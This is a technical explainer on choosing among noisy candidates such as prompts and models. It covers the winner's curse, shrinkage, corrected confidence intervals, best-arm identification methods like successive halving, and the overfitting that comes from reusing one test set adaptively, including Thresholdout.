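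Choosing a model by a noisy score can lead to a worse model as well as an inflated score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this for classifiers whose settings a program tunes automatically. They generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each to reduce its error as estimated by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. On average, the estimated error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because later steps fitted the settings to chance features of the particular sample.

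Cawley and Talbot then compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version on 13 standard benchmarks. The flexible version contained the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never have done worse. Yet the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, while the flexible version did significantly better on only one. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version had the better tuning score but an error rate of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple one. Its extra settings had given the search more ways to find a score that was good by chance. They conclude that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as low bias.

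### Shrinking scores towards the average

If most prompts for a task score around 70%, a prompt that scores 80% on a small test has probably been lucky. Bayesian shrinkage turns this intuition into a calculation. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how true performance varies among candidates of this kind. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that a candidate's score s has standard error σ. The best estimate of its true performance is then

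estimate = m + [ τ² / (τ² + σ²) ] × (s − m)

The fraction in brackets is between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the noise is small compared with the real spread among candidates, so the estimate stays close to the score. If the noise is much larger than that spread, the estimate moves most of the way to the prior mean.

If every candidate has the same standard error, shrinkage lowers the winner's reported performance but doesn't change the order. With unequal standard errors, it can also change the choice. Suppose the prior has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. Candidate A has answered about 130 questions and candidate B about 2,100:

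| Candidate | Score | Standard error | Fraction kept | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 76 | 4 | 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 | 71.2 |
| B | 74 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 73.2 |

A has the higher score, but B is the better choice. Under these assumptions, and with independent errors, B has about an 84% chance of being truly better. A developer who picked the highest score would systematically favour candidates with small, noisy tests.

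The estimate removes the winner's curse because it is already the average true performance of candidates with these scores. Learning that a candidate won adds no information, since the scores determine the winner. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used an approach of this kind, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did the blogger in a related article published a year after theirs.

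*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper on estimating the effects of new product features, claims that Bayesian estimates avoid the overstatement only when the prior is correctly specified. A developer can estimate the prior from the scores themselves. If 20 scores with independent errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and each has a standard error of about 2.3, the variance due to real differences between candidates is about 9 − 5.25 = 3.75. The estimate then keeps 3.75/9, or about 0.42, of each score's distance from the average, so a top score of 76 against an average of 70 shrinks to 72.5. But 20 scores give only a rough estimate of that variance. And if one candidate is a new model that is far better than the others, a prior based on the others will pull its estimate down too far.

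### What the other remedies require

The alternatives to shrinkage don't need a prior, but they have other costs.

| Remedy | Needs more questions? | Main assumption | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh test set | Yes, or fewer for choosing | Nobody used these questions to choose | Uses up questions |
| Repeated splits | No | Every step of the selection is repeated in each split | Describes the selection procedure, not one fixed candidate |
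| Bayesian shrinkage | No | The prior fits the candidates | Understates a real outlier |
| Inference on winners | No | Scores are roughly normal, with known errors and a known selection rule | Can be very imprecise when scores are close |

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh questions that played no part in choosing it. The noise in the new score is independent of the luck that helped the winner get chosen, so the new score is unbiased and the ordinary error bar applies. The second test can take little extra computation. Testing 20 prompts on 400 questions takes 8,000 answers, and testing only the winner on another 400 adds 5%.

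If questions with reliable answers are scarce, the developer has to divide them between choosing a candidate and reporting its score. Splitting 400 questions evenly would raise the standard error during selection from 2.3 to 3.2 points, making a poor choice more likely. The remedy also works only once, because a developer who dislikes the result and tries another prompt has made the fresh questions part of the selection.

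Repeated splits make fuller use of a small set of questions. The developer chooses a winner on one part of the questions, measures it on the rest, repeats this with many different splits and averages the results. Different splits may produce different winners, so the average describes how well the selection procedure works rather than how good any one winner is. An error bar for the average is also hard to calculate, because the same questions appear in many of the splits. Cawley and Talbot cite a proof that no unbiased estimate of the variance exists for the standard form of cross-validation.

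They also tested a shortcut used in some published studies, in which researchers choose the settings once with all the data and then repeat only the measurement, cross-validating with those settings fixed. The shortcut gave a lower error rate than the full procedure on all 13 benchmarks, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points. The gap was often as large as the difference between competing classifiers, even though there were only two settings to tune. Another common shortcut lowered one classifier's measured error rate on the heart-disease data by 1.01 points and another classifier's by only 0.27, so these shortcuts can also distort comparisons.

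### Correcting the winner's score directly

The method of Andrews and colleagues estimates the winner's true performance, μ, without new questions or a prior. Suppose the errors are independent and normal. Given the other scores and the fact that this candidate won, its score follows a normal distribution centered at μ, with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The method finds the μ that makes the observed score the median of this truncated distribution. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low.

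For a winning score of 74 with a standard error of 2.3, the correction depends heavily on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---:|---:|
| 70.0 | 73.9 |
| 73.0 | 71.0 |
| 73.5 | 67.1 |

If the runner-up is far behind, the winner didn't need much luck to come first, so the correction is tiny. If the runner-up is close behind at 73.5, even a much weaker candidate would have to score at least that to win, so a score of 74 is weak evidence of how good the winner is. An estimate of 67.1 for a candidate that scored 74 looks strange, and it would change greatly if the runner-up's score moved by half a point.

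The confidence intervals have the same problem. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), a comparison of remedies for randomised experiments, they can become infinitely long when the best options are close together. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains the problem with a simple rule. When a developer tests whether each candidate beats a baseline, the conditional test at the 10% level confirms that the winner does only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the next smallest. Two candidates with nearly equal results can therefore fail the test, however clearly both beat the baseline.

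Another approach is to widen the ordinary intervals until they cover all the candidates at once, so that the result is valid whichever candidate wins. For 20 candidates with independent errors, each interval has to extend about 3.0 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, or 6.9 points instead of 4.5 in the prompt example. These intervals are wider than necessary when one candidate is clearly ahead. Andrews and colleagues therefore developed a hybrid that combines the conditional interval with a wide interval of this kind, so that near-ties cannot make it excessively long.

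The hybrid interval gives a weaker guarantee than the conditional one. A conditional 95% interval is right in 95% of the cases where a given candidate wins. The hybrid is right 95% of the time on average across all the candidates that might have won, so it could be less reliable for some winners and more reliable for others. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, argues for the conditional guarantee because it applies to whichever option someone adopts. But it also notes that this standard can be so strict that almost no effect is detectable, in which case the weaker one may be more realistic. Near-ties are common when a developer compares many similar prompts, so the hybrid or a fresh test set is likely to be more useful there than the conditional interval.

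Newer methods add randomness to the selection. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose one that does not assume a particular distribution for the data, and they give top-ranked leaderboard models as an application.

### Evaluating the whole search with SIREN

A program that searches for prompts usually generates new ones in response to earlier scores. The final prompt then depends on the questions used in the search, and another run might have produced a different one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that the thing to evaluate is the whole procedure: run the search with a given budget, deploy what it returns and measure performance on new tasks. For a search with budget B on a sample D of questions, the target is

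θ(B) = E[ μ(new task, prompt returned by the search on D) ]

where the average covers different samples D, random choices within the search and new tasks.

Their method, SIREN, estimates something narrower. It starts after the search has finished and works as follows:

1. The developer freezes a shortlist of the prompts that the search found, and sets aside a pool of questions that the search never used.
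2. A program splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. It scores every shortlisted prompt on the scoring half and converts the scores into weights. Prompt k gets the weight exp(S_k/τ) / Σ exp(S_l/τ), where S_k is its score and τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.
4. It calculates the prompts' scores on the held-out half and takes their weighted average. This is the expected score of a developer who picks one prompt at random according to the weights.
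5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.
6. To get a confidence interval, it calculates how much each question affected the final estimate, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and records how much the estimate varies. It doesn't have to run the search again.

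The weights in step 3 change smoothly with the scores, whereas the choice of top prompt can switch abruptly when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals based on picking the top prompt contained the target as little as 89.8% of the time near ties. With smooth weights, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

They then tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with 11 open-weight models, two search programs and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The comparison method reported the highest score that any shortlisted prompt achieved on the whole pool. They computed the reference value by applying SIREN's weighting rule to 100,000 random splits of the same scores.

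| Questions and search program | Top score minus reference | SIREN minus reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

On whether the search had improved on the default prompt, the top score also matched the reference in only 109 of the 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

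These figures make the winner's curse look larger than it was, because the reference is a weighted average over all the prompts rather than the score of the best one. The experiments set τ to 1 and measured scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If one of ten prompts scores 35% and the other nine score 25%, the best prompt gets a weight of only 10.9%, and the weighted average is about 26%, although a developer who deploys the best prompt would get 35%. Much of the gap between the top score and the reference may therefore be the real difference between the best prompt and an average one.

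Zhang, Zhou and colleagues check this by comparing each method with fresh-data results for its own rule. On that comparison, the average error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each gave the right verdict on the default prompt in 165 of the 176 cases. Selection had little room to inflate the scores, since the shortlists held only six or ten prompts and the pools contained more than 1,100 questions. Every method also used questions held out from the search, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a developer would overstate performance by reporting the winner's score on the questions used in the search.

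## Finding the best candidate with limited evaluations

Even after a developer corrects the winner's score, another candidate may be better. Once testing is finished, the developer can use the results to rule out some candidates. If testing is still under way, the developer can also stop evaluating clearly weak candidates and use the remaining questions to distinguish the close ones.

### Which candidates could still be the best

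Separate error bars don't show which prompt is best, because each describes a single prompt, and being best depends on the differences from all 19 others. In the earlier example of 20 prompts with 400 questions each, suppose that one prompt has a true accuracy of 71% and the other 19 have 70%. Each prompt's 95% interval contains its true accuracy about 95% of the time. Yet the best prompt gets the top score only about one time in ten, because it has to beat the highest of 19 other scores, which is usually inflated by luck.

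Multiple Comparisons with the Best (MCB) is a statistical method that gives a set of candidates instead of a single winner, built so that the set contains the truly best one about 95% of the time. A version that uses the paired bootstrap works as follows:

1. For every pair of candidates i and j, the developer calculates j's lead over i, Dᵢⱼ = sⱼ − sᵢ, and its standard error, SEᵢⱼ, from the differences between their marks on each question.
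2. A program draws n questions from the n in the test, with repeats allowed. It uses the same draw for every candidate and recalculates every lead, which gives D*ᵢⱼ.
3. For each candidate i, it records the largest value of (D*ᵢⱼ − Dᵢⱼ) / SEᵢⱼ over all rivals j. This is how far the luck of the draw favoured some rival over i, in standard errors.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and finds the threshold cᵢ that the recorded value exceeds in only 5% of draws.
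5. The developer removes candidate i if any rival leads it by more than cᵢ × SEᵢⱼ. The remaining candidates form the confidence set.

The set fails only if step 5 removes the truly best candidate. No rival is truly better, so this happens only if noise puts a rival ahead by more than cᵢ standard errors, and step 4 limits the chance of that to about 5%. Because mistakes about the other candidates don't matter, the threshold is lower than it would be if every pairwise verdict had to be right.

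For 20 equally noisy candidates, c is about 2.6. If the prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a difference is 2.3 points and the threshold is about 6 points. With a top score of 74%, every prompt that scored at least 68% stays in the set. If all 20 prompts are equally good, the set keeps at least 19 of them on average, which is correct but doesn't help much in choosing one. When candidates tie for best, the 95% guarantee applies to each one separately. *Throwing Vines at the Wall* (2025), which uses a related construction called a model confidence set, warns that a guarantee covering all the tied candidates at once may produce unnecessarily large sets.

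*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applied MCB to data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of open-weight models. When the researchers resampled the test prompts, the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, and the 95% sets held between 8 and 35 models. First place on such a table is therefore weak evidence of being the best. Users may still lose little by following the leaderboard, because the success rates count picking a model 0.1 points behind the best as a failure just as much as picking one 10 points behind.

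Real leaderboards can also have too few questions to rank some pairs of models reliably. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calls a pair of models resolved if the benchmark has enough questions for a paired test at the 5% level to detect the gap between them 80% of the time. On the older Open LLM Leaderboard v1, 11 of 40 pairs were unresolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs were unresolved, rising to 6 when the calculation accounted for questions being grouped by subject.

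The size of the set also depends on what the developer wants the results to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU using 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a wider range, the rank intervals overlapped and three different models could have been fourth. Prompt wording mattered much less. In the bootstrap above, a developer who wants results that generalise to new subjects should draw whole subjects in step 2 instead of single questions.

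### Why close rivals are expensive

Statisticians use the name best-arm identification for the problem of choosing which candidate to test next. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each candidate is an arm, each evaluation is a pull that returns a noisy reward, and the goal is to find the arm with the highest average reward. In the fixed-budget version, the developer sets the number of evaluations in advance and tries to maximize the chance of identifying the best candidate. In the fixed-confidence version, the developer sets an acceptable chance of error, δ, and tries to reach it with as few evaluations as possible. In *FIESTA*, Moss, Moore and colleagues (2019) expect companies to face the fixed-budget version more often. Researchers who want to claim a state-of-the-art model are more likely to need the fixed-confidence version.

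In both versions the cost depends mainly on the gaps between candidates. Suppose two candidates differ by Δ in true performance, and each mark has a standard deviation of σ. After m separate questions each, the difference in their scores has a standard error of σ√(2/m). For the better candidate to score higher 95% of the time, Δ has to be 1.645 of these standard errors, which gives

m = 2 × 1.645² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 5.4 × σ² / Δ²

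For accuracies near 70%, σ² is 0.21:

| True gap | Questions needed per candidate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 114 |
| 5 points | 455 |
| 2 points | 2,800 |
| 1 point | 11,400 |

Halving the gap between two candidates' true average scores quadruples the number of evaluations needed to tell which is better. Asking both candidates the same questions reduces that number, but for a given correlation between their scores, it still grows with the inverse square of the gap.

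With more than two candidates, the usual measure of difficulty adds up these terms:

H = Σ 1 / (μ_best − μᵢ)²

where the sum covers every candidate except the best. Moss and colleagues cite a proof that the number of evaluations needed grows at least in proportion to H × log(1/δ). Suppose there are 16 candidates, with one rival 2 points behind the best and the other 14 rivals 10 points behind. The close rival adds 2,500 to H, and the 14 weak ones add only 1,400 between them. Equal allocation wastes evaluations here because it tests every weak candidate as thoroughly as the close pair. An adaptive method can save most of that effort, but it has little to save if all the rivals are close.

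### Successive halving

Successive halving is a simple method for a fixed budget. It divides the budget equally between rounds, tests all the surviving candidates equally within each round, and then discards the lower-scoring half. With 16 candidates and a budget of 6,400 item evaluations (one candidate answering one item), there are four rounds of 1,600:

| Round | Candidates | New items for each | Items for each so far |
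|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 700 |
| 4 | 2 | 800 | 1,500 |

Equal allocation would test every candidate on 400 items. With the same total number of evaluations, successive halving tests the two finalists on 1,500 items each. If the finalists get different items and their accuracies are near 70%, this reduces the standard error of the difference between them from 3.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Testing all the surviving candidates on the same new items usually reduces the standard error further.

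The drawback is that half the candidates are eliminated after only 100 items and can't return. The best candidate is eliminated in the first round if at least eight of its 15 rivals outscore it. If every rival has a true accuracy of 70% and each candidate gets separate questions, a normal approximation puts the chance of this at about 1% when the best candidate is 10 points ahead, 14% when it is 5 points ahead and 34% when it is 2 points ahead. Equal allocation also does badly with a 2-point lead, identifying the best candidate only about 22% of the time. Early elimination is riskiest when many rivals are close to the best candidate. The risk is smaller when only a few are close, because the best candidate only has to finish in the top half of a mostly weak field.

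Item order, as well as noise, can make early results misleading. If a benchmark lists its items by subject, the first 100 may test only one subject, so the developer should shuffle the items first.

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used successive halving to choose hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its learning rate. Here a pull means training for some more steps, and the developer compares the runs' current losses (errors on held-out data). A run that improves slowly at first but would finish best can be eliminated in an early round, and a larger test set would not prevent this.

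Jamieson and Talwalkar derive a budget that is large enough to prevent this. Let γ(t) be the largest distance that can remain between any run's current loss and its final loss after t steps. Once two runs have both come within half of their final gap, their order cannot change. Number the runs from best to worst, and let tᵢ be the number of steps after which γ is at most half the final gap between run i and the best run. Successive halving is then certain to return the best of n runs if the total budget exceeds

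2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ × max over i ≥ 2 of [ i × (1 + tᵢ) ]

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The corresponding budget for equal allocation is n × t₂, because every run has to train long enough to separate the two best. In the formula for halving, the large t₂ is multiplied by only 2, though the factor in front can cancel the saving when the other gaps are also small.

In practice, developers rarely know γ. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without it, no finite amount of training can prove that a run is the best or that a discarded run would not have caught up. Even so, they report that halving typically reached comparable test accuracy about ten times faster than the baseline methods.

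### FIESTA and stopping at a chosen confidence

FIESTA was an early application of these methods to models that process language. The candidates were small neural networks that judged the sentiment towards particular targets in restaurant reviews. For each evaluation, Moss and colleagues trained a model with a new random seed and a new split of the data, so the scores included both training noise and data noise.

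The first test used a fixed budget of 204 evaluations for 12 models. Successive halving chose the best model in 99% of runs, compared with 85% for equal allocation, which evaluated each model 17 times. Successive halving evaluated each model only four times in the first round, and the two finalists ended with 54 evaluations each.

For fixed confidence, they used top-two Thompson sampling. This method estimates the probability that each model is the best, starting from three evaluations of every model. At each step, it draws two different models according to those probabilities, evaluates one of the two at random and updates the probabilities. It stops when one model's probability of being the best exceeds the chosen level. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws only one model at each step, so a model that is well ahead gets nearly all the evaluations, even though evaluating the others more would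 identify the best model sooner.

With eight models and a 95% confidence target, top-two sampling needed 130 evaluations on average. Testing all the models equally, with the same stopping rule, needed 281. Both methods chose correctly in all 500 runs. Top-two sampling took anywhere from 27 to 518 evaluations, so a developer who chooses fixed confidence cannot know in advance how many a run will need. A variant of ordinary Thompson sampling that evaluated four models in parallel needed 282 evaluations on average, about as many as equal testing at this confidence level.

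A developer who stops testing when the results look decisive also needs a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks, because ordinary tests assume a single check at a planned sample size. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and recalculated standard 95% rank intervals 200 times as the results came in. At least one false claim appeared in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the error rate was below 4%.

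Their own method treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. To test whether model j is better than model l on questions from a wider population, the gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction λ of current wealth on each item:

new wealth = old wealth × [ 1 + λ × (mark of j − mark of l) ]

If j is not better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks it. For each possible ordering of the models, Khosravi and Huo average the wealth from all the bets on claims that would be false under that ordering, and discard the ordering once the average reaches 20. In the simulation with six equal models, this method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

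The method also lets the developer stop testing some models earlier than others. Using recorded results for 395 models, Khosravi and Huo needed 6.2% of the evaluations in a full run to determine whether each model was among the top three on MMLU. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, they needed 31% of a full run, because a larger share of those models scored close to the top-three cutoff. These results concern ranks on the full set of MMLU questions, so they don't account for how the ranks might differ if MMLU had used other questions.

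### Choosing which answers to label

Sometimes the candidates' answers are much easier to get than verdicts on them. *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM Selector, a method for this situation. It starts with a pool of queries and all the candidates' answers, and chooses which queries to send to the evaluator.

For each chosen query, the evaluator compares every candidate's answer with that of one baseline model and records a win, draw or loss. LLM Selector assumes that the best candidate loses to the baseline with probability ε_loss, draws with probability ε_draw and wins otherwise. At the start, every candidate is equally likely to be the best. After each labelled query, LLM Selector multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of its observed outcome and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so candidates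 that keep winning gain probability.

To choose the next query, the program estimates how much each possible label would reduce uncertainty about which candidate is best. Since it doesn't have the labels yet, it predicts them with ten simple text models that count short sequences of words. These models rate an answer higher when it resembles the other candidates' answers to the same query. They measure quality poorly, but they affect only which queries get labelled. When the labelling budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the highest win rate on the labelled queries.

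Durmazkeser and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks with 151 models in total, using language-model judges as the expensive evaluators. To find the best model in every run, it needed 58% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on Arena-Hard, 50% fewer on MediQA and 40% fewer on MT-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, it needed about as many. The savings were also uneven when the researchers accepted any model whose win rate was close to the best model's:

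| Benchmark | Candidates | Change in labels, within 1 point of the best | Change in labels, within 5 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arena-Hard (dialogue) | 68 | −59.6% | −58.4% |
| MT-Bench (dialogue) | 6 | −40.0% | −42.7% |
| MediQA (medical questions) | 9 | −13.7% | 0% |
| Bingo (images and text) | 31 | −7.7% | +6.0% |
| Flickr30k (images and text) | 51 | −3.4% | −36.5% |
| AlpacaEval (dialogue) | 53 | +7.1% | −35.9% |

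The comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of five alternatives did best on each benchmark, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. However, the program doesn't reduce the number of answers to generate, since every candidate has to answer every query before the selection starts. Each label also involves many verdicts, about one per candidate. The "best" model in these tests is the one the judge would rank first if it saw all the answers, so a consistent error by the judge would carry over into the choice. And because the program picks queries that separate the candidates well, the winner's win rate on them is not a fair estimate of its performance on the whole pool.

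### Searching a range of settings with noisy scores

Settings such as the learning rate can take any value in a range, so a developer cannot test every value. Bayesian optimisation relies on similar settings usually performing similarly. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the scores so far. For every setting, tested or not, the model gives an estimate of true performance and how uncertain that estimate is. A rule called an acquisition function then calculates how useful testing each setting would be, and the program tests the most useful one.

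A common acquisition function is expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[ max( μ(x) − best score so far, 0 ) ]

where μ(x) is the unknown true performance of setting x. This works when scores are exact. With noisy scores, the best score so far is likely to be a lucky one, for the same reason that winning scores overstate performance. The bar is then too high, so the program undervalues tests of settings that would be real improvements. If it also returns the setting with the best observed score at the end, it may return the luckiest setting instead of the best.

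Suppose that before any tests, true performance has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 3, and that each score has a standard error of 4. Setting A, which is unlike anything else tested, scores 78. Settings B and C are neighbours whose true performances have a correlation of 0.9, and both score 76. The Gaussian process gives these estimates:

A: 70 + [ 9 / (9 + 16) ] × 8 = 72.9

B and C: 70 + [ (9 + 8.1) / (9 + 8.1 + 16) ] × 6 = 73.1

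A has the best observed score, but B and C have the higher estimates because their scores support each other.

Unlike standard expected improvement, noisy expected improvement doesn't treat the best score as exact. The program uses the Gaussian process to draw many plausible sets of true performances for the tested settings. It calculates the expected improvement over the best value in each set and averages the results, so one lucky score can't determine the baseline alone.

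The knowledge gradient instead measures how much a test would improve the final choice:

KG(x) = E[ highest estimate after testing x ] − highest estimate now

Both terms use the Gaussian process's estimates instead of raw scores. When the search ends, the program returns the setting with the highest estimate, even if nobody has tested it. Wu and Frazier (2016), in *The Parallel Knowledge Gradient Method for Batch Bayesian Optimization*, extend the knowledge gradient to several simultaneous tests. They show that it reduces to expected improvement if scores are free of noise and the final choice has to be a setting already tested. With noise, the knowledge gradient can also favour retesting a setting, which has no value when scores are exact. In their experiments on test functions and hyperparameter tuning, their method generally matched or beat the others, and they report that the advantage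 was especially large with noisy scores. However, the knowledge gradient takes a lot of computation, and it needs simulation when several tests run at once.

Wu and Frazier assume that the noise in each test is independent. This assumption fails if the developer tests every setting on the same questions, so a program that treats a repeated test as a new one will underestimate the uncertainty in its estimates.

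### Accepting a near-best candidate

The smaller the gap between two candidates, the more evaluations it takes to find the better one, and the less there is to gain from finding it. With a gap of 10 points, choosing by coin toss has an expected regret of 5 points. Testing until the choice is right 95% of the time cuts this to 0.5 points and takes about 230 evaluations in total. With a gap of 1 point, reaching the same accuracy takes about 23,000 evaluations and cuts the expected regret from 0.5 points to 0.05. This is a tenth of the benefit for a hundred times as many evaluations, so the average reduction in regret per evaluation is a thousandth as large.

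Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, build this trade-off into the objective. Instead of fixing a budget or a confidence level, the developer minimises

expected penalty for a wrong choice + c × expected number of evaluations

where c is the cost of one evaluation in the same units as the penalty. The penalty can be the regret, or a fixed amount for any wrong choice.

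With two candidates and a fixed penalty of 1 for choosing the wrong one, testing can at best halve the expected total cost of guessing when the gap between the candidates is below σ√c, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and c is the cost of one evaluation. Guessing without any tests has an expected cost of 1/2, and below that gap no method can guarantee an expected total cost of less than 1/4. For example, if a wrong choice costs as much as 10,000 evaluations, c is 0.0001. If scores lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so the threshold is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point.

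The developer doesn't know the gap in advance, so Harding and Kandasamy propose a method called DBCARE that adapts to it. Each round, DBCARE tests every remaining candidate once and drops any that is clearly worse. It also caps the number of tests per candidate, and if several remain at the cap, it picks the one with the highest average. For two candidates and a fixed penalty, the cap is 1/(2ec) tests each, where e is about 2.718. In this example, that is about 1,840 tests each. The method stops long before the cap when the gap is large. If it still can't separate the two candidates at the cap, further testing is unlikely to improve the choice enough to justify the extra tests.

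A developer with a finished set of results can use MCB in a similar way, because its threshold also limits the regret. Suppose all the differences have the same standard error and threshold. With about 95% confidence, the top scorer's true performance is then behind the best candidate's by no more than

c × SE − (its lead over the runner-up)

For the 20 prompts on 400 shared questions, this is about 6 points minus the lead. Guaranteeing a regret below 2 points, even if the top prompts tie, would take about 3,600 questions.

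Neuhof and Benjamini suggest deciding in advance what difference is too small to matter, and testing only for larger differences. For MMLU, their example is 2 percentage points of accuracy. The developer should choose this margin from knowledge of the application or from data not used in the comparison, because a developer who sets it after seeing the results can make almost any two candidates look equivalent.

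## What repeated use of one test set does

A developer rarely tests a fixed list of candidates and stops. More often the developer tests a prompt, looks at the score, writes a new prompt and tests that one on the same questions, sometimes for months. This is adaptive reuse: later candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write it as

f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

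where f_t is the t-th candidate, R₁ to R_{t−1} are the scores reported so far, and A is whatever procedure the developer follows.

In adaptive reuse, a developer uses test scores both to decide which candidates to create and to choose the winner. When the developer lists the candidates in advance, the scores are used only to choose the winner. Adaptive reuse also differs from training on the test items, where the model learns from the questions or answers themselves. In adaptive reuse, information about the test set enters development through the scores, even if the developer never looks at a question.

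### How fast the error can grow

Suppose a developer fixes k candidates and then tests them all on the same n questions. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that any one score is far from its long-run average. Adding up that chance over the k candidates gives

P( any score is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

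ε = √( ln(40k) / (2n) )

With 4,000 questions, this is 2.1 points for one candidate and 4.0 points for 10,000. The error grows with the square root of (log k)/n, so testing many candidates adds surprisingly little error.

The calculation fails under adaptive reuse, because it counts only the candidates that the developer tested. The developer might have tested quite different ones if the scores had come out differently, and the bound has to cover those too. Blum and Hardt show how much this can matter with an attack on a leaderboard. In an example with 4,000 yes/no questions, it works like this:

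1. The attacker submits k sets of answers, all chosen by tossing coins.
2. The attacker keeps the sets that scored at least 50%, which is about half of them.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the kept sets, and submits the result.

The kept sets score about 50.6% on average, purely by luck. In the majority vote, these small excesses add up, while the random disagreements between the sets mostly cancel. A normal approximation gives the following scores:

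| Random sets submitted | Highest score among them | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

The second column shows the winner's curse for a fixed list. The third shows what adaptive reuse can add with just one more submission. That last submission depends on whether each of the k sets scored at least 50%, so it could have been any of up to 2ᵏ submissions. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in the bound turns log k into k, which raises the error from order √(log k / n) to order √(k/n).

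In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst working with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on random labels. The analyst had used the test set only to check each attribute, which many people would regard as good practice. A developer who tries many small changes to a prompt, keeps the ones that raised the score and combines them is doing something similar.

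### Limiting what the scores reveal

If the number of possible histories determines the error, a developer can reduce it by revealing less about the test set. Dwork and colleagues describe a scheme, SparseValidate, in which a program answers only yes/no questions about the test set. For instance, a developer might ask whether a prompt's test score is more than 3 points below its score on the development questions. The program stops answering after a set number of failures.

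Suppose the developer asks 100 such questions and at most five candidates can fail. The answers can then form about 79 million possible sequences, compared with about 10³⁰ without that limit. On 4,000 test items, the limit lowers the 95% error bound for the candidate the developer ends up with from 9.6 points to 5.2.

Their main method, Thresholdout, also returns a corrected score when a candidate fails. A program holds the test set (the holdout) and does the following for each candidate:

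1. It calculates the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold T, such as 1 point, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout score plus some more random noise, and deducts one unit from a budget B.
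5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A set of open development questions could also serve as the training set, since the guarantee holds for any source of first estimates. The noise makes the procedure differentially private, meaning that changing any one holdout item hardly changes the probabilities of the procedure's answers. The developer therefore learns almost nothing about individual items and cannot fit a candidate to their quirks.

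With suitable settings, every answer is within τ of the true average with probability 1 − β, as long as the number of overfitted candidates stays below B. The required holdout size grows only logarithmically with the total number of candidates, so the developer can check very many of them if few overfit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

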